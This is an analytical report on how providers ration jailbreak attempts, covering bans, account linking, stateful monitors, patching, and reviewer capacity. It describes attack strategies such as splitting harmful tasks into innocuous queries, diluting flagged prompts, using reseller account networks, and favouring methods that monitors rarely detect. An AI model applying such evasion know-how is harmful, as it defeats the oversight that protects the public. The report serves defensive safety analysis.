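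Other researchers have tried to train models to be easier to monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that obscured reasoning "need not be inevitable". One of its methods rewards a model when its written reasoning leads a monitor to the correct conclusion. The model then gains nothing by hiding a fault from the monitor, but the method requires knowing the correct conclusions during training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), similar training made it easier to predict from a model's partial reasoning whether its final answer would be safe. The improvement appeared on all three benchmarks, for two monitors that read the reasoning and for a probe of the model's internal activity.

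These results are promising for monitors, but a developer still needs to know whether training against one test also weakens the tests held in reserve. Researchers could take several tests for the same misbehavior, train a model against one, and measure how often the others catch the misbehavior that remains. If the reserved tests did nearly as well as before, developers could train against some tests and keep others for the final check. If the reserved tests also got worse, they would give much less protection than developers would expect from their original error rates.

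## The case for rationing the attacker

Developers can decide to stop overusing a test, but attackers have no reason to stop until somebody makes them. Security engineers have long handled this by limiting guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which a computer could try almost instantly. But if a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong PINs, a thief has only a 0.03% chance of guessing a random one. In terms of the union bound N × p, the engineer accepts the fairly large p of a weak secret and limits the risk by keeping N, the number of guesses, small.

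### Passwords and codes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a cap of this kind for logins in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. The system must then disable the password or code generator, and the owner has to link it to the account again. A attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success. NIST chose 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering a locked account, and agencies may set a lower cap.

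The cap limits consecutive failures, which is weaker than limiting the total. Once the owner logs in, the system should disregard earlier failures, so that an attacker can't easily lock the owner out. An attacker who makes 99 guesses between each of the owner's daily logins therefore gets about 36,000 guesses a year, and their chance of guessing a six-digit code rises to 3.5%. The cap also gives less protection to passwords that people choose. If one person in 200 uses the most popular password, a single guess succeeds 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the risk from 100 guesses at a random code.

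For fingerprints and faces, the cap is 50 failures, or 100 if the system can detect fakes, with a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after the first few. The system is allowed to wrongly match at most one impostor in 10,000, so by the union bound the risk is at most 0.5% or 1%. But that error rate is a test average for impostors who make no special effort, much like a model's failure rate on a fixed set of requests. It doesn't cover an attacker with a good copy of the owner's fingerprint.

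### Encryption keys

Encryption standards limit the use of each key, and here a proof determines the limit. Modern algorithms hide a message and also let the receiver detect tampering. Every message encrypted with the same key gives an eavesdropper slightly more to work with, and cryptographers have proved bounds on how much this helps. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, collect these bounds in a draft for the Internet Research Task Force. For AES-GCM, a widely used algorithm, an eavesdropper's advantage in telling encrypted messages from random data is at most

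(s + q + 1)² / 2^129,

where q is the number of messages and s is their total length in blocks of 16 bytes. A designer chooses an acceptable risk and solves for q. With messages of about 1,500 bytes and a target of 2^−50, or about one in a million billion, a key can protect roughly 6 billion messages before the software has to change it.

TLS 1.3, which protects much of the web's traffic, has a similar rule. Under *Limits on Key Usage*, a section of the 2018 standard, software using AES-GCM can encrypt about 24 million full-size records (some 390 gigabytes) on a connection and should change the key before reaching that limit. The safety margin is about 2^−57. (Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, replaced the 2018 standard in July.)

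An attacker can also forge messages, hoping the receiver accepts one. Each forgery needs a correct tag, and a shorter tag is easier to guess. For the same target of 2^−50, Günther and colleagues allow up to 2^64 failed forgeries with AES-GCM's 128-bit tag, but only 8,192 with AES-CCM-8's 64-bit tag. Some versions of TLS close the connection after the first failure, so the attacker gets one try per connection.

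Changing the key works because the eavesdropper's advantage grows with the square of the amount of data. If ten keys each protect a tenth of the messages, each carries about a hundredth of the original risk, and all ten together carry about a tenth. Dividing up jailbreak attempts doesn't reduce the total risk if each attempt has the same chance of success. A thousand attempts at p = 0.001 carry the same risk whether the attacker makes them against one model or spreads them over ten equally robust ones. Replacing a filter helps against an attacker who learns from refusals only if what they learned fails on the new filter.

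The designer of a password or encryption system knows the chance that a guess succeeds, at least when the secret is random, and the system detects every wrong guess. A language model provider has only a measured estimate of that chance, p, and often can't tell an attempt from an ordinary question.

### Detecting an attack in progress

Machine learning researchers first tried to recognize attacks in progress on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a particular picture can send thousands of slightly different versions and learn from the labels. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a stateful defence, which judges each query together with earlier queries from the same source. Their detector keeps a history of each account's queries and compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones in that history.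 If the average distance to those 50 is too small, the provider bans the account.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they took 14,720 and 325,200 queries on average and set off 288 and 6,377 detections. Both rates are about one detection per 51 queries, the maximum for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. If each detection gets an account banned, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter a single picture. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own detector, and the most effective one succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections per success. They calculated that an attacker who avoided every ban would spend about $1,500 on queries at Google's prices at the time, compared with about $20 without the defence.

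The defence helps only against an attacker who needs a particular picture mislabelled. The classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker content with any mislabelled picture could expect to find one after trying about 13 ordinary images.

Later detectors, such as Blacklight, compared each query with queries from all users and rejected close matches instead of banning accounts. Blacklight stopped every standard attack in its developers' tests. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then defeated four stateful defences, including Blacklight and Chen's original design. Their best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on several datasets, where earlier attacks on the strongest defence had almost always failed.

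The new attacks used the defence's own reactions, since each rejection or ban reveals something about what the detector treats as too similar. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and estimated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account and would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough. A detector that only rejects queries gives away the same kind of information, but the attacker keeps the account. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues also consider accounts so cheap that bans alone are little obstacle.

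Making the detector stricter catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. This trade-off is hard to avoid because some legitimate sources, such as security cameras, send many nearly identical images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors.

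*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check, which tracks how the classifier's confidence changes from one similar image to the next. An attacker chooses each image in response to earlier results, so the changes form a pattern that should not appear in a camera's frames. In tests on mixed sequences of queries, the detector caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. It also withstood the attack that had defeated the earlier defences. But a 6% false-positive rate is too high for automatic bans. If one sequence in 1,000 came from an attacker, about 60 innocent sequences would be flagged for each real attack.

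### Charging for information

A provider can also make attackers do more computation for each query. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* against customers who train a copy of a model on its answers. Before a user can read an answer, their computer has to find a string whose hash, a code computed from the string, begins with k zeros. This takes 2^k tries on average, but the server can check the result in one step. Each additional zero doubles the work, so adding six or seven multiplies it by about 100.

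The server chooses k according to how much information the user has already received, which it estimates with tools from differential privacy. The owner trains a group of models on the training data and has them vote on each query. The server adds more to the user's running total when the models disagree, because an answer reveals little about the data when nearly all of them agree.

In the experiments, attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as honest users'. The puzzles multiplied the computation attackers needed by up to 100 and the computation honest users needed by less than two, without changing the model's answers.

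Privacy accounting is easier to use for rationing than for a guarantee. A guarantee needs an upper bound on what each answer leaks, but rationing only has to require more work from attackers than from everyone else, so a rough estimate may be enough. The method assumes that attackers' queries look different from honest ones. Dziedzic and colleagues modelled honest users as sending random examples of the kind the classifier was built for. An attacker with plenty of similar data can copy a model with fewer than 10,000 queries and would probably have to do about as much work as an honest user.

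Higher prices also deter only attackers with little to gain. In the best-of-N experiments, getting GPT-4o to give harmful answers to half the requests cost $9. A hundredfold price increase would raise this to $900, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

### What providers limit now

Companies that sell access to language models limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and customers who pay more usually get higher limits. These limits mainly control cost and keep the service available, and they give little protection against repeated attempts. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the faster of their two standard attacks would finish in about eight minutes. An attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would have even odds of succeeding within 23 seconds.

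A limit set for safety has to be far lower. To keep the chance of any success at 1% when p is 0.001, the provider can allow only ten attempts in total, not ten per minute. Nobody could sell a service limited to ten queries per customer, so the provider has to count suspected attempts instead of queries and close the account when there are too many.

Providers do ban accounts for misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible, and Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. Its report didn't specify how the work was spread across accounts, so it is hard to tell how much the attackers did before the bans.

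Identity checks make a ban harder to evade, because a banned customer can't simply sign up again with another email address. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Trusted-access programs, such as the one OpenAI opened for cybersecurity in 2026, give verified professionals more freedom to do sensitive work. They also let a provider apply stricter filters to everyone else, since those filters then block fewer people with a legitimate need.

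### The race between success and a ban

How much a ban helps depends on how likely the attacker is to succeed first. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a ban with probability d, and that the two outcomes are independent of each other and of earlier attempts. A successful attempt counts even if it also leads to a ban.

Let S be the chance that the account succeeds before the provider closes it. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it neither succeeds nor leads to a ban, and the attacker is back where they started. So

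S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S,

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.05, S is 1.96%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without a ban, a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

| Chance of a ban per attempt (d) | Account succeeds, p = 0.1% | Account succeeds, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 16.8% |
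| 20% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When p is much smaller than d, the result is close to p/d, so making the model ten times harder to jailbreak helps about as much as making attempts ten times easier to detect. Repetition raises the chance of detection as well as the chance of a jailbreak, so a monitor that misses 95% of attempts is more effective than it looks in a test of single queries. When d is 5%, an account has only a 1% chance of lasting 90 attempts, while an attacker with p = 0.001 needs 693 attempts for even odds of success.

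Repetition also gives the provider a way to avoid banning honest people. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of an honest user's queries, the rate that Chen and colleagues aimed for. A provider that bans on the first flag would ban most such users within 1,000 queries, but it can wait for several flags:

| Flags before a ban | Attacker succeeds first | Honest user banned within 1,000 queries |
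|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 0.4% |

Waiting for the fifth flag before closing an account makes the attacker almost five times as likely to succeed, but it makes the honest user more than 150 times less likely to lose the account. Honest users get this protection only if false flags are scattered at random. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions look dangerous will collect five flags quickly.

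The formula can greatly underestimate the attacker's chance of success if its assumptions fail. For example, if the provider reviews flags once a day and the attacker makes another 1,000 attempts before the review, the chance rises from 2% to 64%.

Some methods of attack are also harder to detect than others. Suppose the monitor never detects one attacker in ten and flags 5.6% of the others' attempts, so that the average is still 5%. If all the attackers keep trying, 11.6% of them succeed on average, because the undetected ones always succeed eventually. A provider that measures d on known jailbreaks will miss this, and attackers have good reason to look for methods with a low d. The 2% figure also covers only one account, and a banned attacker may be able to open another.

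### Tasks split over many queries

Dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking questions raises p, because the model answers most of them, and lowers d, because a monitor is unlikely to flag any one of them. Suppose an attacker needs 12 answers, the model always gives them, and each query has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker gets all 12 about 80% of the time.

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on questions that leading models will usually answer directly. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that an attacker would have a reason to split. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the WMDP test to be more dangerous, and kept those that met three conditions:

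- Strong models willing to answer all agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused.
- Weak models with no safeguards usually got the answer wrong.

About 1% of the candidates survived, leaving 50 biology questions. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, then split each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. Every attack had a budget of 12 calls to the stronger model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

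| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. The clearest result is for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best but answered 48.3% of the smaller questions. Some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model alone did about as well as random guessing. Splitting helped less on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, where models refused less often to begin with.

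Brown and colleagues then tested how well monitors could detect the attacks, using the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on single parts of a split question. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so split questions were still harder to detect than jailbreak prompts.

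A stateful defence did better. For each user, it kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400, and a second model judged them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the judge can connect the prompts.

An AUC of 0.86 is still modest for a system that bans people. If scores for harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a provider that accepted false alarms on 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of harmful ones. At an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6%. Ordinary customers may be easier to clear than these figures suggest, because the harmless users in the test also asked about hazardous subjects, using split questions from WMDP.

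Attackers can also hide harmful queries among harmless ones. A simpler defence that looked only at a user's most recent prompts worked well when half of the user's prompts were harmful, but failed when the attacker added enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of view. Keeping the most suspicious prompts prevents this, since harmless ones don't displace them. But Brown and colleagues found that dilution could significantly raise the false-positive rate for every monitor they tried. The longer an honest user's history, the more likely it is to contain 30 prompts that look bad together, so the monitor has to distinguish patient attackers from honest heavy users.

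## Whether limits hold when attackers use many accounts and share what they find

In the race between a jailbreak and a ban, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and a 5% chance of a ban succeeded on about 2% of accounts. With fifty accounts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0196)^50 = 63%.

An attacker with 35 accounts has even odds of succeeding, and one with 100 has an 86% chance. At that ban rate, an account lasts about 20 attempts, so 50 accounts allow about 1,000 attempts. Bans therefore limit an attacker only as far as new accounts are hard to get.

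The 63% assumes that the provider treats the fifty accounts as fifty strangers. If the first ban led the provider to all the others, the chance would drop back to 2%. For the cases in between, suppose the attacker uses the accounts one at a time, and each ban exposes the whole group with some fixed probability. The race formula then applies again, with accounts in place of attempts:

| Chance that a ban exposes the group | Success with 50 accounts | Success with unlimited accounts |
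|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 52% | 67% |
| 5% | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Even a weak ability to link accounts helps the provider a lot. If one ban in ten exposes the group, the provider will usually find it within twenty bans, so extra accounts soon stop being useful.

The 63% figure also assumes that the accounts succeed or fail independently. Suppose half of all attackers have a method that works on 3.9% of accounts, and the other half have one that never works. The average is still 2% per account, but an attacker with fifty accounts succeeds only 43% of the time. If attackers instead learn from bans, so that their chance per account doubles after every ten, fifty accounts give a 99.9% chance of success.

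### How many accounts attackers can get

The best public evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

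The companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To keep the total risk from 20,000 unlinked accounts at 1%, a provider would have to limit the risk from each account to one in two million. If each attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban, the model could fail on only about one attempt in 40 million.

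Anthropic linked many of the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But the post leaves out how long accounts lasted, how many Anthropic banned, and how often one ban led to others, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

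In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. They said the companies spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, using software that switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies advise American developers to compare activity across providers, since a campaign may look small to any one provider. A White House memo from April, quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, also mentions "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

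Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and China has dismissed the US government's claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But the large resale market matters more here than who used it, because anyone who can pay a reseller can get around a limit of one account per customer.

### Copying needs volume, but misuse may not

A single answer adds very little to a training set, so a company that copies a model needs a great many answers. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, about 1,500 exchanges would have remained, probably too few to be much use. Someone who wants help with one crime, however, may need ten answers or only one, so blocking 99% of their attempts just means they have to try more often.

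Volume also makes copying easier to notice. In Anthropic's example, a harmless-looking prompt about data analysis stands out only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Ten dangerous questions from one account form no such pattern. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that attackers can get accounts, but little evidence of whether a provider could link the accounts of someone who needs only a few answers.

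Finding a jailbreak can take many attempts, which gives the provider a chance to notice, but using one that someone else found takes very few.

### Paying for the search once

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many kinds of prohibited requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain that these are more worrying than isolated failures because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Such a person needs a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question.

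A limit on each account does little once such a method is public. In the race example, the first success takes about a thousand attempts and fifty accounts on average. Suppose the result is a universal jailbreak that works on 90% of attempts, and the finder posts it online. A newcomer with one fresh account then has a 99% chance of succeeding before being banned. Even if the provider learns to ban half of all such attempts, that chance only falls to 95%. The provider chose its limit for an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt, but anyone who uses the posted jailbreak has a 90% chance.

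Attackers may search for jailbreaks outside the provider's system. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that jailbreaks found on small models with downloadable weights also worked on leading commercial systems. A provider attacked this way would see no failed attempts before the first successful one.

### How long the search takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures the hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers took ten minutes to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

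This is real progress, but the comparison has several limits:

- It covers only two systems. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system that it has tested.
- For the first system the testers used a jailbreak that was already public, while for the second they had to develop a new one. The ten minutes therefore leave out the work of whoever found the first jailbreak.
- Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. In a talk about the same work, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives an example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones.
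- The institute measured whether the model complied, which doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a beginner could have used them.

Davies, who works on the institute's tests, calls time "a pretty rough metric". It also covers only the time spent finding a jailbreak, not using one. If a hundred people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, that works out to about four minutes per person, less time than the testers needed to jailbreak the weaker system.

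The research organization FAR.AI estimates the cost in money instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that reliable jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for chemical, biological or cyber attacks cost less than $300 each. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. That is a large difference for a person working alone, but $14,000 is not much for a criminal group or for a hundred people contributing $140 each.

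### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how much searching by attackers a defence can withstand. That defence, Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody got all ten in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). This version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

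A public trial in February 2025 had a different result. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get a model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

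The two results are compatible. If universal jailbreaks were found at random, on average once every 1,600 hours, a 4,720-hour search would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Real attackers would often have to follow the instructions to find out.

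*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer designs against the previous one. It counted a discovered attack as high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it got them for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per million attempts | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
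| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version had one high-risk find in about 1,736 hours of attacks, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But one find is very little data. If this version were no better than the previous generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk finds in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement.

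The zeros in the last column also depend on who was looking for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-filter design, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

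If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting the account banned, 198,000 attempts would use up about 9,900 accounts. Needing that many accounts would stop nearly any individual, but the reseller that Anthropic described ran twice as many at once.

### Patching after the first few uses

Defenders can reply that they don't need to prevent every jailbreak if they can quickly block the ones attackers find. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known attack methods. They gave a language model one successful example of each, had it write about a thousand variations per method, and trained a filter on those variations.

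The filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same methods and more than 15 for altered versions that were new to it. The variations lowered the average success rate over both kinds of attack from about 12% to 1.3%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

In the race example, a jailbreak that works on 90% of attempts gives a newcomer a 99% chance of success before a ban. If a patch cut the chance of every attempt by a factor of 240, this would fall to 7%. For an altered version, with a cut by a factor of 15, it would fall only to 56%, so an attacker who changes the method a little can recover much of what the patch took away. (Real patches probably reduce some attempts' chances much more than others'.)

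In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results from a filter in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs some of the authors. A mostly automated system writes new training examples and retrains the filter in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Doing the same by hand took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

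Those hours start when staff confirm a threat. If a thousand people a day use a new jailbreak, it works about 800 more times during a 20-hour update, on top of the times it worked before anyone noticed. The system also starts from at least 30 examples of each threat. For kinds of harm that nobody has named yet, it alerts staff only when it finds a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations, so a small group that uses a jailbreak a dozen times might never trigger an alert.

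How long each jailbreak lasts matters as much as how often people find one. Suppose people discover universal jailbreaks at random, on average once a month. If each works for 30 days, at least one is available 63% of the time. If each works for three days, that drops to 10%.

Bounties can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working by giving the finder a reason to tell the developer first. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an offer of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, so that Anthropic could fix the flaw before anyone misused it. A bounty is less likely to persuade someone who wants to use the jailbreak or can sell it for more.

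A patch may also fail or be hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from testing the final version.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause great harm. It works better when a misuser needs the model's help for weeks, because the patch can arrive before they finish. A weapons project with many steps might require help for that long, but a patch on the second day won't stop a user who collected all the answers on the first.

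### Models that anyone can download

None of these limits apply to a model whose weights are public. A user who runs it on their own computer has no account to lose and can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. The UK AI Security Institute points out that such users can also switch off any filters and cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls.

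Limits on a commercial model therefore reduce risk only while that model can do something dangerous that downloadable ones can't. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

### Figures that providers could publish

Providers already hold most of the data needed to determine how well account limits work. For accounts banned for misuse, they could publish the typical number of suspicious queries before the ban, the share of bans that led to other accounts within a day, and the share later reversed. The last figure matters because strangers can share an office network or a payment card, and a provider that links accounts too readily will ban innocent people. Providers could also publish the time from a jailbreak's first known use to a working patch.

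An outside team could test the linking rate with the provider's permission, but without telling the staff who handle bans. The team would open fifty accounts through ordinary resellers, make attempts until the provider closed the first account, and count how many of the other 49 were still open a week later. If nearly all were still open, a provider should add up the risk over every account an attacker can afford. If nearly all were closed, the 2% for a single account would be about right for the whole group, at least until somebody published a jailbreak that works on the first try.

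## Whether monitoring holds up as use grows

A provider can close an attacker's account only after a monitor flags something the attacker did, and on a large service almost everything a monitor flags is harmless. Suppose users send a billion requests a day and one in ten million is harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. A typical day then looks like this:

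| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | about 1 million | about 999 million |

This monitor is 990 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, but harmful requests are so rare that only one alarm in about 10,100 is genuine. The odds that an alarm is genuine equal the odds that a request is harmful, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in ten million.

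The same arithmetic causes trouble even when the target is fairly common. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check papers for false references. If 2% of references are false, GPT-5.1 is wrong about roughly 24 of every 25 references it flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer false references, but its flags were right more than twice as often because it raised far fewer false alarms.

Growth alone doesn't change the share of alarms that are genuine. Ten times the traffic brings ten times as many genuine alarms, false alarms and misses, but the number of people who can read the alarms rarely grows tenfold.

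### Why reviewers' capacity sets the threshold

Most monitors give each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose the provider's reviewers can review 10,000 alarms a day. If they read a random 10,000 of the million alarms, they will find about one of the 99 genuine ones. They will find many more if the provider raises the threshold until only about 10,000 harmless requests a day score above it.

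The next table shows the downside of doing so. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, set to match the monitor above.

| Requests a day | Harmful | Affordable false-alarm rate | Share caught | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 0.01% | 96% | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 0.001% | 88% | 12 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 75% | 254 |

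The monitor separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in every row. But as traffic grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, misses grow more than 500-fold, because a fixed team of reviewers can check only so many flagged requests and the threshold for flagging has to rise. A detection rate measured before launch therefore holds only for the threshold used in that measurement.

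*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that uses language models to check its AI system's answers. Once real failures had become rare, false alarms far outnumbered them, even at a false-alarm rate as low as 1%, and overwhelmed the analysts. The company reduced the alarms from its 21 automated checks to a number people could read, and used a set of severe failures to make sure the checks still caught the worst cases.

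Some review queues have closed. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as bugs below 5%. HackerOne paused another bounty program in March 2026 because submissions had overwhelmed the people sorting them.

A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, only 1,000 false alarms a day would remain, and together they would still catch 98% of harmful requests. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the second monitor also flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, reviewers would face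 100,000 false alarms a day.

Reviewers can also prioritize alarms better. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a reviewer could prevent, and the resources that would take. In the paper's test, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, though the result depends on assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

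### What providers report

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

Anthropic reversed about one in nine appealed bans, but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because many innocent people won't appeal, and some bans are for being in an unsupported region or for other breaches of the company's terms that may have nothing to do with harmful requests. The workload is about 2,200 appeals a day.

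Other safeguards act without a reviewer. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 detects a risky biology request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and later retrained the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Soon after launch, diversions of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. No team could read that many conversations, but an honest user whose request is diverted still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Even at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's best Constitutional Classifiers, a billion harmless requests a day would lead to 500,000 refusals.

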